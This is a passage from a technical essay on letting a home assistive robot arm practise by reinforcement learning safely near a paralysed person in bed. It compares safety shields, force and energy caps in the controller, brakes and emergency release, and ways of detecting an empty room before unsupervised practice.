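Setting the lower figure on the basis of paralysis alone would be risky, because the limit has to cover every way her hand can move. A spasm may be much faster than voluntary movement, and a caregiver might lift her arm at ordinary human speed. A lower limit would fail when she moves unexpectedly. An engineer would need to measure her spasms and add a generous margin, and the shield would have to return to 1.6 m/s whenever another person is near the bed.

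When Thumm and colleagues treated every contact as trapped contact, which has tighter energy limits, progress fell only from 92.6% to 82.3%. The drop would probably be larger at a bedside, where more of the arm's path runs close to a body. Still, the result suggests that a designer could always assume the user is trapped and the robot would remain useful.

Slowing the arm near her might even improve what the robot learns. Under a reward like RECAP's, the robot would lose 50 points for every extra second of slow movement over her lap, so with practice it would favour routes that avoid her body.

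### Blankets, trays and spasms

SARA shield's guarantee holds only if several assumptions about the person and the room are true. The first is that the shield receives the position of each body part to within a fixed error and delay. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system and write that depth cameras or laser scanners would also work, but none of these can detect a hand under a duvet.

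A cautious shield would assume that a hand might be anywhere under the duvet, which would slow the arm over most of the bed. A shield that assumed there was no hand unless one was visible would be worse with a learning robot than with one whose policy is fixed. It would let the arm move faster over the duvet than over a visible hand, so a reward for speed would teach the robot to move its arm over the duvet.

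The shield also needs a map of every surface that could trap somebody. It represents walls, floors and tables as fixed shapes, but a bedroom has trays that swing, a backrest that tilts and a wheelchair that is in a different place every evening. If a tray is missing from the map, the shield may treat a hand lying on it as free to move. For an edged tool, it would then permit 0.375 J instead of 0.02 J, almost 19 times as much energy. Treating every contact as constrained removes this problem but gives up the ten percentage points.

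The assumption that nobody moves into harmful contact is harder to fix. SARA shield allows for a person moving at 1.6 m/s in any direction when it calculates where they could be, but it counts only the arm's own motion when it calculates the energy of a collision. A designer could add the person's speed to the arm's, but the limit for a 4 kg arm with an edged tool meeting a free hand is 0.43 m/s. If a spasm can move the person's hand at 0.5 m/s, even a stationary arm would exceed that limit. The only remedies are to keep sharp tools out of the person's reach or not to use them during practice.

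The model is also incomplete. Its energy limits cover the hands, arms, torso and head, but not the legs, which may have the most fragile bones. It has no entry for a ventilator hose or a cup of tea. A designer could add the hose as an object that the robot's arm must never touch, if the cameras can follow it.

### Safety estimates that come from data

A model that covers cups, hoses and drawers may be too hard to write, so some researchers train a network to recognise danger instead. The usual tool is a safety critic, which estimates the probability that an action will lead to a failure. Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMimic*, use a form that they credit to earlier work by Srinivasan and colleagues:

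$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s_t,a_t) = I(s_t) + \big(1-I(s_t)\big)\,E\big[I(s_{t'})\big]$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and $s_{t'}$ is a state that follows the action. The estimate is 1 if the current state is unsafe, and otherwise it is the chance that a later state will be. A shield built on this critic blocks actions whose estimate exceeds a threshold.

Recovery RL (2021) pairs a safety critic, which estimates the risk of each action, with a second policy trained to return the robot to safety. When the estimated risk is too high, this recovery policy takes over until the risk falls. Krasowski and colleagues group Recovery RL with methods whose guarantees are at best probabilistic, because such methods can miss an unsafe action.

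SafeMimic lets a wheeled robot with arms learn a household task from one video of a person doing it. Bahety and colleagues used simulated failures to train a separate critic for each of six problems: arm collisions, base collisions, joint limits, excessive force, losing a grasp and dropping an object. The robot tries variations on the person's movements and rates each by the highest of the critics' risk estimates. If every variation looks too risky, it reverses its last action and tries another way. After 50 unsuccessful actions, it goes back further and changes its grip.

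In tests on seven tasks, such as putting food in a fridge and filling a pot, 0.6% of the robot's actions were unsafe, compared with 14.2% when it explored without the critics. That still means about six unsafe actions in every thousand, and the robot needed about 15 minutes of trial and error for each stage of a task that involved handling objects. The critics also blocked some actions that would have worked.

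Bahety and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated scenes must resemble the real ones and that the critics cover only the kinds of failure listed in advance. None of the six kinds of failure is specific to people. The critics might predict a collision with a leg as well as one with a table, but nothing in their training distinguishes a trapped hand from a free one. Reversing the last action is a sensible way to retreat over a kitchen counter, but over a bed it could hit the user's arm if the arm has slid into the space the robot just left.

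### Retreating to an earlier position

*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a danger predictor to a frozen vision-language-action model. The predictor uses camera images, joint readings and the proposed action to estimate how likely a hazard is and how soon it might occur. It makes separate estimates for hazards involving the robot itself, such as a collision or a stuck arm, and those involving objects, such as a cup falling over. About once a second, a small decision network lets the arm continue, saves its current position as a safe waypoint, or sends it back to an earlier waypoint. After going back, the model tries again and may do something different because its actions are partly random.

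In simulation with the model OpenVLA-OFT, the share of attempts with a hazard involving the robot fell from 22.9% to 5.7%, while task success stayed at about 68%. In tests with 25 attempts per task, hazards fell by about 78% on two real arms that folded cloth, stacked cups and put a toy in a drawer.

Pulling back was an important part of this. With another model, $\pi_0$, 20.8% of attempts had a hazard involving the robot. Drawing a new action on the spot reduced this to 16.6%, while SafeLoop, which pulls the robot back, reduced it to 5.2%. This fits the argument that a robot should retreat rather than stop beside somebody who cannot move.

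But 5.2% would still mean about 31 of 600 practice attempts, and Lou and colleagues say that a safe waypoint is "not a formal certificate". SafeLoop also can't undo an irreversible change, such as a spill. Its timing is another problem at close range, because an arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels 25 cm between decisions made one second apart, compared with 1 mm between checks by the Thumm and Althoff shield.

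SafeLoop's tests used frozen policies. A policy that is still learning tries new movements, which can take the arm into situations the predictor wasn't trained on, where the predictor's estimates are least reliable. Training may also reinforce dangerous actions that the predictor wrongly allows. Suppose the predictor blocks 95% of dangerous short cuts. The other 5% go through, and if they save time without causing a recorded failure, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent.

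### X-Safe: sampling a simulated copy of the scene

X-Safe, the shield by Beaudin and colleagues, needs no examples of failure. It simulates the robot and the objects around it, and a standard program tests whether a given arm position would cause a collision. X-Safe draws 1,024 random positions from a region around the current one and tests them all. It then cuts away the parts of the region where collisions occur, draws new samples and repeats this until few enough of them collide. If the proposed action might take the arm out of the remaining region, X-Safe shortens the action without changing its direction, which is a form of masking.

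The guarantee is statistical. With the experiments' settings, there is at most a 0.5% chance that more than 2% of the remaining region is unsafe. This is weaker than guaranteeing at most a 0.5% chance of collision, because an action could land in the unsafe 2%. Beaudin and colleagues assume that actions fall evenly across the region, but a learner that gains from cutting corners will favour the region's edges. The bound also grows with each action and reaches 100% after 200 actions, when it no longer guarantees anything. The paper's formula seems to require about 2,100 samples for these settings, if its logarithm is natural, so the formal guarantee may be weaker than stated.

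In practice, X-Safe did better than its guarantee. On a simulated Franka arm picking up cans among clutter, it cut the share of time steps spent in collision from 31.3% to 0.04%, while task success fell from 73.3% to 66.4%. On a real arm with an obstacle in its usual path, the policy hit the obstacle in all 25 runs without X-Safe and hit nothing in 25 runs with it. Success fell from 52% to 44%, and successful runs took almost twice as long.

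When X-Safe cannot verify a region in time, it moves the arm toward the middle of the region it has found so far, away from obstacles. Beaudin and colleagues tried stopping the arm instead, and success on the simulated task dropped from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck near objects. On the real arm, the retreat sometimes led to a loop in which the policy moved the arm toward the obstacle and the fallback moved it away. A shield for an arm working near someone's face would need to recognise such a loop and withdraw the arm completely.

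X-Safe assumes that obstacles stay still while the arm moves past them, and Beaudin and colleagues leave people and spilled liquids to future work. The collision test doesn't cover objects missing from the simulated copy. In a bedroom, X-Safe could keep the arm off the bed frame and the lamp, but its calculation could be wrong if a blanket has slipped since the last camera image.

A home robot could combine these programs. SARA shield, or something like it, would check every final command and limit the energy of any collision, while a learned predictor would detect a tilting cup, which SARA shield doesn't model. If the predictor made the robot move back to an earlier position, that movement would also have to pass the shield's check, because a caregiver may have since leaned over the bed and into the robot's path.

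## Limits on force, speed and workspace in the controller

SARA shield needs to have a hand's position to protect it, and it may not have that position when the hand is under a duvet. The robot's low-level controller, which turns commands into motor torques hundreds of times a second, can apply cruder limits without that information. It can cap the arm's force and speed, and keep the arm out of parts of the room. These limits hold whatever the policy commands, provided the learning program cannot change them.

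### Capping the push

Impedance control makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected the gripper to a moving target. The policy moves the target, and the controller produces a force of

$$F = k_p\,e + k_d\,\dot e + F_{ff} + F_{cor}$$

Here $e$ is the gap between the gripper and its target, $\dot e$ is how fast the gap changes, $k_p$ is the stiffness of the spring, and $k_d$ is the strength of the damper. $F_{ff}$ is any force the program adds deliberately, and $F_{cor}$ compensates for effects of the arm's motion.

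When the arm presses steadily on something, the gap between the gripper and its target position stops changing, and the force is roughly the stiffness times that gap. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a target 30 cm inside the mattress, the controller would command a push of 300 newtons. If the controller always keeps the target within 10 mm of the gripper, the push is only about 10 newtons, the weight of a litre of water.

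*SERL* (2024), which describes a software package for reinforcement learning on real robots, limits force in the controller. The policy sends ten targets a second to this controller, which runs 1,000 times a second. Limiting the policy's own steps instead would have made learning very slow, because the arm would have had to cross the table in tiny increments. With the force limit in the controller, a Franka arm learned in 20 minutes to insert a component into a circuit board, then succeeded in all 100 test trials. A force limit therefore need not prevent learning, although this one was meant to protect the arm and delicate parts, not people.

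The 10 newtons cover only the spring. For a largest permitted gap $\Delta$ and a controller frequency $f$, the full bound in *SERL* is

$$k_p\,\Delta + 2\,k_d\,\Delta f$$

At 10 mm and 1,000 Hz, the damping term is $20\,k_d$ newtons, or 1,000 newtons with a plausible $k_d$ of 50 newton-seconds per metre. The bound is so loose because it allows for the gap to swing from one extreme to the other within a millisecond, a relative speed of 20 m/s. An arm cannot move that fast, but a target can jump, so the controller should smooth the target as well as cap it. In a steady push, the damping term is zero and the 10 newtons remain.

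None of this limits the first blow, when a trapped body part has to absorb most of the arm's kinetic energy. Treating the tissue as a spring of stiffness $k_t$ gives a peak force of about

$$F_{\text{peak}} = v\sqrt{k_t\,m}$$

If the tissue pushes back with 20 newtons per millimetre of compression, a 4 kg arm arriving at 0.25 m/s produces a peak force of about 71 newtons, seven times the capped push. The cap doesn't slow the arm before contact either, because the target can move another 10 mm every millisecond.

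A cap on force at the gripper may not protect a user lying under the forearm. Pushing with 10 newtons at a gripper 80 cm from a joint takes a torque of 8 newton-metres at that joint. If the forearm is resting on the user's chest 20 cm from the joint, the same torque presses on her with 40 newtons. A designer therefore has to limit the torque at each joint too.

Some learning systems bypass the spring. HIL-SERL uses the same bound on position error for most of its tasks, but *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two fast-moving tasks in which the policy sends commands to a feedforward force-and-torque controller instead. A cap on position error has no effect there, so the designer must cap the commanded force. A force cap is also needed if the policy can choose the stiffness, because a 10 mm gap at 3,000 newtons per metre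 produces 30 newtons.

A softer spring isn't always safer, because it stores more energy at the same force. A spring of stiffness $k_p$ pushing with force $F$ stores $F^2/(2k_p)$ of energy, which it can release if the trapped limb slips free. At 10 newtons and 1,000 newtons per metre, this is 0.05 J, less than half the blunt-impact limit for the face. A spring ten times softer, with its stretch capped at 100 mm, pushes with the same 10 newtons but stores 0.5 J.

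### Capping the energy of a moving arm

ContactRL, which Mulkana and colleagues published in December 2025, limits the arm's kinetic energy. A small UR3e arm takes objects such as screws from a person's open palm, where some contact is hard to avoid. The policy learned in simulation, with rewards for reaching the object, touching gently and moving smoothly. A version rewarded only for reaching the object exceeded the 50-newton limit in 52% of simulated runs. Adding a reward for gentle contact cut this to 13%, and the final version cut it to 0.2%. The final version succeeded in about 87% of runs, compared with 33% for CPO, the constrained learning method that limits the size of each update.

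That reward is still higher for a hard grab than for no grab. Reaching the object earns 500 points and each newton above 50 subtracts two, so the penalty does not cancel the bonus until the force reaches 300 newtons. This is a good reason to have a separate force limit that the learner cannot exceed, whatever the reward.

On the physical robot, the controller checks the commanded speed every 4 milliseconds and requires

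$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,m\,v^2 \le 0.30\ \text{J}$$

With an effective mass of 0.93 kg, the highest permitted speed is about 0.80 m/s. If the policy commands a higher speed, the controller scales it down and keeps the direction. In 360 handovers with twelve healthy people, the force on their palms stayed below 10 newtons.

These results are encouraging, but the policy's gentle approach probably explains them more than the energy cap does. If all 0.30 J went into a trapped hand, the force would reach about 110 newtons at the tissue stiffness assumed above, more than twice the limit the cap is meant to enforce. A force of 10 newtons corresponds to contact at only about 0.07 m/s. The policy was also frozen during the trials, so they don't show what the cap alone would do with a half-trained policy.

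Mulkana and colleagues had told participants to be cautious, and some also helped the robot by moving their hands slightly to complete a pickup. When the arm reached for 30 random positions without help, it came within 1 cm of the target only half the time. If it missed, a person who cannot move her hand would have to wait while the arm tried again against her palm.

The 0.30 J cap is below the ISO limit for a blunt contact with the hand (0.49 J) but 2.7 times the limit for the face (0.11 J). The permitted speeds depend heavily on the effective mass.

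| Energy limit | Speed at 0.93 kg | Speed at 4 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 J, ContactRL's cap | 0.80 m/s | 0.39 m/s |
| 0.11 J, blunt contact with the face | 0.49 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| 0.02 J, edged tool on a trapped hand | 0.21 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

ContactRL uses the same mass for every posture. If the true figure were 3 kg, the low end of the range that Kirschner and colleagues gave for a Franka arm, then at 0.80 m/s the arm would carry 0.97 J, almost nine times the face limit. A controller can avoid this error by recalculating the effective mass at every step:

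$$m = \frac{1}{n^{\top} J\,M^{-1} J^{\top} n}$$

$M$ describes how the arm's mass is distributed in its current posture, $J$ relates joint speeds to the speed of the point of contact, and $n$ is the direction of motion. For the woman in bed, it would need to do this for the elbow and forearm as well as the gripper.

An energy cap does not limit a sustained push, because an arm that presses without moving has no kinetic energy, so the controller also needs a force cap. Zhang and colleagues also describe energy tanks, in which the controller tracks the energy it puts into its surroundings. Once the arm has used up its energy allowance, the controller stops adding energy, even if each push was within the force limit.

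### Walls, joint ranges and banned objects

A virtual wall is a boundary in software that the controller doesn't let the arm cross. It can be written as an inequality such as

$$k(s) = r - \lVert p(s) - p_{\text{head}} \rVert \le 0$$

which keeps a point $p$ on the arm at least $r$ away from the head. The controller needs one such inequality for every part of the arm that might cross, and it has to brake early. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s that slows by 2 m/s every second needs 1.6 cm to stop.

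The obvious workspace limits for a bedside robot are barred zones around the user's head and torso, but these have to account for the bed's movement. If the user's head is 70 cm from the hinge of the backrest, raising the backrest from flat to 45 degrees moves her head about 54 cm. A zone fixed to the room would then be in the wrong place. The controller could use a sensor on the backrest to move the zone, or the designer could bar every position her head can reach, which takes up much more of the room.

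Limits on the joint angles are simpler because the arm measures its own joints reliably. A minimum elbow angle can keep two segments from closing on a wrist. Joint limits can also shorten the arm's reach during practice. Suppose the arm reaches 85 cm and the nearest part of the user is 60 cm from its base. Limiting its reach to 45 cm leaves a 15 cm gap but only 28% of the floor area it could otherwise cover. On a wheeled robot, the reach limit preserves this gap only if the wheels are locked.

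The controller cannot make a carried object safe, so some objects, such as sharp, hot or heavy ones, should be banned from practice. The arm could use its force sensors to enforce a weight limit, putting down anything over 100 g. This would exclude a full cup, but a camera or a force sensor cannot detect whether its contents are hot. It is more reliable to have a caregiver set out a tray of practice objects and a virtual wall keep the gripper away from everything else. A 30 g plastic cup falling 30 cm lands with about 0.09 J, which is just under the face limit and a tenth of the energy of the 300 g mug.

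### ATACOM: choosing only among permitted movements

A limit that only blocks commands wastes attempts and, like a projection shield, can keep the learner from finding out which commands were far too fast. ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", translates every command into a permitted movement. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an explanation by the method's developers, compares this to moving on a sphere, where the motion stays on the surface if the velocity always points along it.

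In the simplest case, the gripper moves along a line toward a wall at distance $d$. ATACOM adds a variable $\mu$ for the room left before the limit, so that $k(s)+\mu=0$, and lets the arm move only in ways that keep this equation true. The policy's command $u$ then becomes the speed

$$\dot d = \frac{\alpha(d)}{\sqrt{1+\alpha(d)^2}}\;u, \qquad \alpha(d) = e^{\beta d}-1$$

where $\beta$ sets how close to the wall the slowing begins. With $\beta$ at 10 per metre, a command of 0.20 m/s toward the wall passes almost unchanged at 30 cm. At 10 cm it becomes 0.17 m/s, at 2 cm 0.04 m/s, and at the wall zero. Two different commands still produce two different speeds until the arm reaches the wall, so the learner can tell them apart.

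In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) used ATACOM to enforce limits on a KUKA arm while it learned air hockey on a real table. There were 14 limits on joint positions and seven on where the gripper, elbow and shoulder could go. The policy had scored in 87% of simulated attempts but scored in only 12% on the real table. After 3,000 practice attempts over about 24 hours, with a second robot putting the puck back, it scored in 71%. Performance fell over the first 500 attempts before it improved. The largest violation of the limits in the tests was close to zero.

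This is the best evidence here that a robot arm can learn a lot by trial and error within fixed limits. The limits were based on the arm's joints and a stationary table, so the controller had their exact positions.

Small violations remain because a digital controller acts in steps. When the task was simulated with an accurate model of the arm, 0.1% of training attempts broke at least one limit. The rate rose when the model overestimated how fast the arm could move. A designer can allow for small errors by placing the wall a few centimetres farther from the user. Liu and colleagues' results also suggest assuming a slower arm when its speed is uncertain.

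Moving obstacles are harder to avoid. In another simulation, a robot had to get past ten obstacles that moved in fixed patterns at up to half its own top speed. When the program was given their velocities, the robot reached its target without a collision every time. When the program treated them as stationary at each step, the success rate fell to 55%. With obstacles up to one and a half times as fast as the robot, the success rate was only 87% even with exact velocities. A hand in spasm may well move faster than a slow bedside robot arm, and the hand's velocity is hard to measure in time.

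*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) extends ATACOM to people by using a learned function that gives the distance to a complicated surface, such as a human body. According to Liu and colleagues, this let a wheeled robot avoid a person while holding a cup upright in a shared workspace. But ATACOM checks only the next step. Robohub gives the example of a prey animal that avoids each predator but still ends up surrounded. An arm could similarly become trapped between a tray, a chest and a caregiver through a series of permitted movements.

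Another drawback of the original method near a person is that it slows movement in both directions. At 2 cm from the wall, a command to retreat at 0.20 m/s is also cut to 0.04 m/s. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) correct this in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* by ignoring any limit that the arm is moving away from. They tested the change only in simulation, on air hockey and drone flight. It made learning faster, and violations were usually similar or fewer, except early in training. They note that the faster motion in air hockey may cause small violations, because the method's model of the arm leaves out the motor torques and the low-level controller. A fast retreat is useful near someone who cannot move, as long as nothing of hers is behind the arm.

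Designers can restrict the learner further by building in knowledge of the task. Padalkar (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, reuses templates designed to help people steer a robot through everyday tasks such as pouring a drink. The pouring template divides the task into approaching, tilting and pouring, and the learner explores only the movements allowed in each phase.

A later method in the thesis starts from human demonstrations and varies the movement most where the demonstrations differed. If every demonstrator went through a narrow gap in the same way, the robot barely experiments there. With it, a real arm learned to join a cable connector in 45 attempts on average. The method would suit a bedroom, where people demonstrating how to pass a cup over someone's legs would presumably all keep clear of them. But it rules out any better route that nobody demonstrated.

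### Light arms, padding and weak motors

Software limits stop working if the software fails, so it helps if the arm physically cannot do much harm. The simplest measure is to make the arm light. At 0.25 m/s, an arm with an effective mass of 1 kg has 0.03 J of kinetic energy, well below the face limit, while the 4 kg arm has 0.125 J.

Padding lowers the peak force by stretching the impact over a longer distance. If the 4 kg arm is covered in foam that compresses 1 mm for every 2 newtons, the peak force at 0.25 m/s falls from 71 newtons to about 21. The foam compresses by about 11 mm, so it has to be thicker than that. Foam does little to reduce the force of a sustained push, and designers cannot put much of it on gripper fingers or a fork.

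Weak motors limit how hard an arm can keep pushing, but they must still be strong enough to lift the payload. For example, a 2 kg arm that is 80 cm long, with its weight centred halfway along, needs about 12 newton-metres of torque at the shoulder to lift 500 g at full reach. Two thirds of that torque just holds up the arm. When the empty arm presses downward, its weight adds to the motor's force, and it can push with about 25 newtons. If springs or a counterweight balance the arm, the motor needs only a third of the torque and the arm can push with just 5 newtons.

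An arm that can lift an object at full reach can also press on a person there with at least that object's weight, whatever its design. For a 500 g load, that is about 5 newtons. If the user wants the arm to lift a 2 kg saucepan, its motors must be able to press on her with about 20 newtons, and only software can prevent them from doing so.

### Letting go of a trapped limb

Many robot arms have spring-loaded brakes that close when the power fails. They keep the arm from falling, which is usually what people nearby need. But if the arm has already trapped the user's hand against a tray, the brakes keep the hand trapped. They also make a soft arm rigid. Under impedance control with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a hand that jerks upward can push the arm 1 cm with 10 newtons. A braked arm hardly moves, so the hand takes the full force of the spasm. If the bed's backrest is still rising,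 its motor presses the user against the arm, so the stop button should stop the bed too.

An arm without brakes has the opposite problem: it falls when it loses power. If the 2 kg arm goes limp with its gripper 30 cm above her, it can land with up to 2.9 J, nearly twice the blunt limit for the chest. If it is already touching her, it will rest on her with about half its weight. A balanced arm avoids both problems because it stays where it is without power and a caregiver can easily push it aside. A load in the gripper upsets the balance, which is another reason to practise with light objects.

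While the power is on, a controller can release a limb quickly by moving the spring's target to the gripper's current position, which reduces the spring force to zero. The arm can then back out the way it came. An emergency stop that immediately cuts the power prevents this. For this user, a stop should probably release the pressure and withdraw the arm before the brakes close.

A powered retreat could make things worse if somebody pressed the button because the controller is faulty. A separate, simple controller could handle the retreat, with a timer that cuts the power after a second or two regardless. A small battery would let the retreat run during a power outage. Caregivers also need to be able to release the brakes by hand without tools, and to force the gripper open if it has closed on a finger. Both manual releases depend on another person being in the home, since the user cannot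 operate them with a trapped hand.

### Feeding, dressing and other tasks that need contact

Of the three limits, a limit on speed hinders learning the least. If each practice attempt includes 5 m of arm movement, slowing from 0.40 to 0.10 m/s adds about 38 seconds, or a little over six hours across 600 attempts. The arm can make up that time overnight if its practice disturbs nobody. Limits on force and workspace hinder learning more because they rule out whole tasks or the most important part of a task. For example, a fridge door may need 20 newtons or more to open, so an arm capped at 10 newtons might never open it.

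| Task | Limit in the way | What the arm could still practise |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a cup | Barred zone, for the last few centimetres | Gripping, lifting and carrying to the edge of the zone |
| Opening a fridge | Force cap | Reaching for and gripping the handle |
| Feeding | Barred zone around the face | Picking up food and holding it level |
| Wiping the face | Barred zone around the face | Wetting and folding the cloth |
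| Dressing | Barred zone and force cap | Picking up the garment and opening a sleeve |

For feeding, a designer can leave a narrow corridor in front of the mouth that opens only when the user asks for a bite and stays closed during self-practice. Inside the corridor, the controller would apply the face limit, a lower force cap and an approach to the mouth that practice doesn't change. The feeding arm that Nanavati and colleagues tested already explores only at the plate, so these restrictions would prevent little of the learning that such an arm now does.

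Dressing has no equivalent corridor, because the robot has to work around the whole arm and shoulder with cloth touching the user throughout. The cloth also carries force across any wall, so a gripper 30 cm from her body, outside the barred zone, can still wrench her shoulder if the sleeve catches on her thumb. The force cap limits that pull, but 10 newtons may not be enough to get a tight sleeve over a stiff elbow, and raising the cap raises the force on her shoulder by the same amount. Mulkana and colleagues suggest that ContactRL could extend to dressing and bathing, but they tested only handovers, and they note that comfort also depends on how long contact lasts and how large an area it covers.

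## Practising only when the person is out of reach

Keeping a person out of a learning arm's reach prevents contact, whereas limits on force and speed only make it gentler. A household could let the robot practise when nobody is at home, when the user is behind a closed door or beyond the arm's reach, or when she is within reach and a trained attendant has a hand on the stop button. All three reduce the time available for practice, and the users who would gain most from a better robot also tend to spend the least time away from it.

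### An empty home

In the running example, 600 attempts of two minutes each take 20 hours. If the woman goes out for five hours a week, the arm needs four weeks, assuming each attempt starts as soon as the last one ends.

The robot also needs time between attempts. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, timed a small arm that moved a cube onto a tray and back with nobody resetting the scene. The arm spent about a quarter of its time, or roughly ten seconds per attempt, returning to its starting pose and checking where the cube was. Over 600 attempts, that adds 1.7 hours. If the arm also spends a minute carrying the cup back each time, the total is nearly 32 hours. If the person goes out twice a week for two and a half hours, and half an hour of each outing is set aside for checking the room and tidying up, the robot has four usable hours a week. Practice then takes about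 eight weeks instead of four.

People with severe paralysis vary widely in how much time they spend away from home. *Functional recovery priorities and community rehabilitation service preferences* (Lam, Koljonen and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 48 people with tetraplegia in Hong Kong, who went out for leisure for an average of 11.8 hours a week. That average would shorten the basic four weeks to less than two. But answers ranged from 0 to 60 hours, and three of the 48 people were bedbound. The survey left out medical appointments, which would add some hours. It also recruited people through a clinic and two support organisations, so it may have missed the most isolated.

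*Socio-health factors, ability to perform instrumental and basic activities of daily living* covers people who depend on others for daily activities, for many different reasons. About a third of the wheelchair users were homebound before the COVID-19 confinement and 56.1% were afterwards, meaning that they went out only for something unavoidable, such as a medical consultation. According to *Association between the different basic activities of daily living*, needing help to get from chair to bed contributed more to being homebound than any other limitation. People who need that help are also likely buyers of a bedside arm. If the robot practises only while the user is out, it gets no practice time with a user who never leaves.

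Her absence doesn't guarantee an empty home either. In *Informal Caregivers in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, a study of carers in Utrecht and Sheffield, 89% lived with the person they cared for. A partner may go out with her, but may also stay behind to sleep or do the laundry.

Practice should begin with a signal from a person, because a calendar entry doesn't prove that anyone has left. Whoever takes the user out has usually just helped her out of bed, so they know the bed is empty. That person could press a button by the front door. The arm would then wait to start practising until the door had closed and the sensors had found nobody within its reach for several minutes.

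The session should end when the front door opens, when there is any sign of a person, or when the agreed time runs out. Somebody walking at 1.2 m/s covers the 8 m from a front door to a bedroom in under seven seconds. The arm can easily stop in that time, but it may not be able to put a cup down and fold itself away, so it should stop and stay still until a person has looked at it.

### Detecting a motionless person

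The dangerous mistake is to treat an occupied bed as empty. Motion sensors are particularly likely to cause it, because a paralysed person asleep under a duvet hardly moves.

| Sensor | What it registers | How it can miss someone | Motionless person in bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door switch | A door opening | The person was already inside | Missed |
| Pressure mat on the floor | Weight on the mat | The person is in bed, or stepped over the mat | Missed |
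| Weight sensors under the bed legs | Weight on the bed | The person is elsewhere in the room | Detected |
| Radar | Reflections, mainly from things that move | Stillness, or furniture in the way | Often missed by standard processing |
| Camera | Visible shapes | Bedding, darkness or a blind spot | Easily missed under a duvet |

Radar works in the dark and takes no pictures, which makes it attractive for a bedroom. The software distinguishes people from furniture by subtracting whatever stays the same from one moment to the next. This also removes most of the signal from someone lying still, except for small movements such as breathing.

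Trinh and Shaker (2026), in *Lightweight Range–Angle Imaging Based Algorithm for Quasi-Static Human Detection*, measured the effect with a low-cost radar on the wall of a furnished room in a care facility. A standard detector found three people lying on a sofa in only 33%, 62% and 49% of frames. Their method, which looks for a single compact bright patch in the radar image, found them in 87%, 94% and 93%. The sofa had no duvet or bed rails, so a bed might give worse results.

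Pooling many radar frames helps. In *Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar*, Trinh, Thai and Shaker (2026) had seven people lie on the floor as if they had fallen. The manufacturer's processing detected them in 82% of frames on average, and a new method detected them in 92%. In the hardest trial, the rates were only 27% and 40%. Trinh and colleagues suggest raising an alarm only if a large share of the frames over about 20 seconds show somebody, to avoid tiring staff with false alarms.

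A practising robot needs a rule that treats the room as occupied on less evidence. This radar records 200 frames in 20 seconds. With the manufacturer's processing, an empty room produced false detections in about 1% of frames, or two in 200, while the worst trial with somebody present would average 54 detections in 200. Treating the room as occupied when more than 20 frames show somebody would separate the two cases, but only if the misses are scattered. If a bed rail hides somebody's chest, the radar may miss them for the whole 20 seconds and for the next hour as well. Manufacturers would have to test difficult cases like this, as *HOOD* (2023) did for another radar system with people who held their breath, lay down or were partly hidden.

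The arm may also mask a faint signal from the bed, because it is a large moving object in the radar's view. Radar is therefore most useful before practice, while the arm is still. Once the arm is moving, door switches can detect arrivals and weight sensors can detect a person in bed. The arm should start only if every sensor indicates an empty room, and stop if any sensor indicates a person. The designer should also make a cut cable or a dead battery register as "occupied".

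### Getting stuck with nobody to help

Robots can practise alone for a long time under the right conditions. Telrandhe and Sharma cite earlier work in which a robot hand trained for over 60 hours without a person resetting the scene. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review, cautions that a robot with few manual resets may still rely on a prepared workspace, a backup controller or corrections from an expert. Wen and colleagues' clean-up robot, for example, also had people supervising it for safety.

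FIND, the system that chose its own practice tasks, needed a person's help about once every 15 attempts. That is a nuisance when a caregiver is in the next room, but in an empty home the first stuck object ends the session. If the cup-fetching arm got stuck at the same rate, it would complete about 15 attempts per outing, so 600 attempts would take at least 40 outings, or 20 weeks at two outings a week.

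With the pauses and resets counted above, the arm has time for about 38 attempts per outing, in which it would lose two or three cups. If a caregiver set out five cups, the arm could keep practising to the end of about nine outings in ten, as long as a lost cup didn't get in the way of the others.

Fang and colleagues note that putting displaced objects back can be harder than the original task. FIND avoids most of that work by pairing tasks that undo each other, but many assistive tasks, such as feeding someone yogurt, can't be undone.

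A robot can also waste the time a person is out without losing anything. In the first ten-minute session that Telrandhe and Sharma recorded, failed attempts took up 56% of the execution time. Near the end, the arm twice hovered a centimetre or two above the cube without grasping it, and its program would have repeated the 48-second attempt indefinitely. Over two and a half hours, that would be about 150 useless attempts.

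An arm has little to gain from stopping after a couple of failures. In five later sessions, totalling 51 minutes, placing the cube worked in 60% of attempts overall and in 62% of those that came straight after a failed placement. A rule that called for help after two failures in a row saved no robot time, although five sessions are too few to settle the matter. If attempts are independent and 40% fail, all five attempts in a run of five will fail by chance about once in 100 runs. An arm in an empty home could reasonably switch to another task after five failures in a row, having lost about five minutes.

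Telrandhe and Sharma propose choosing each attempt by its expected benefit minus its costs:

$$G - \lambda_t\,t - \lambda_d\,d - \lambda_h\,h$$

Here $G$ is the expected gain in skill, $t$ the time, $d$ the distance the joints travel, and $h$ the number of times a person has to step in. Each $\lambda$ sets how heavily $t$, $d$ or $h$ counts against an attempt. They have not yet run this rule on a robot. In an empty home, $\lambda_h$ should be very high, because nobody can step in before the user returns. The arm would then choose attempts that rarely leave a mess, even if it learned less from them.

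Shortening each attempt may be the quickest way to save time. In ENPIRE, Xiao and colleagues used an automatic reset that placed the robot directly at the start of the hardest phase, such as the moment before a pin enters its hole. If the cup-fetching arm practised only the grip, 600 attempts of 30 seconds each would take five hours, not counting resets, which is as long as the person is out in one week. But a company would have to prepare the reset and the success test in advance for each task it offered.

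### What the user comes home to

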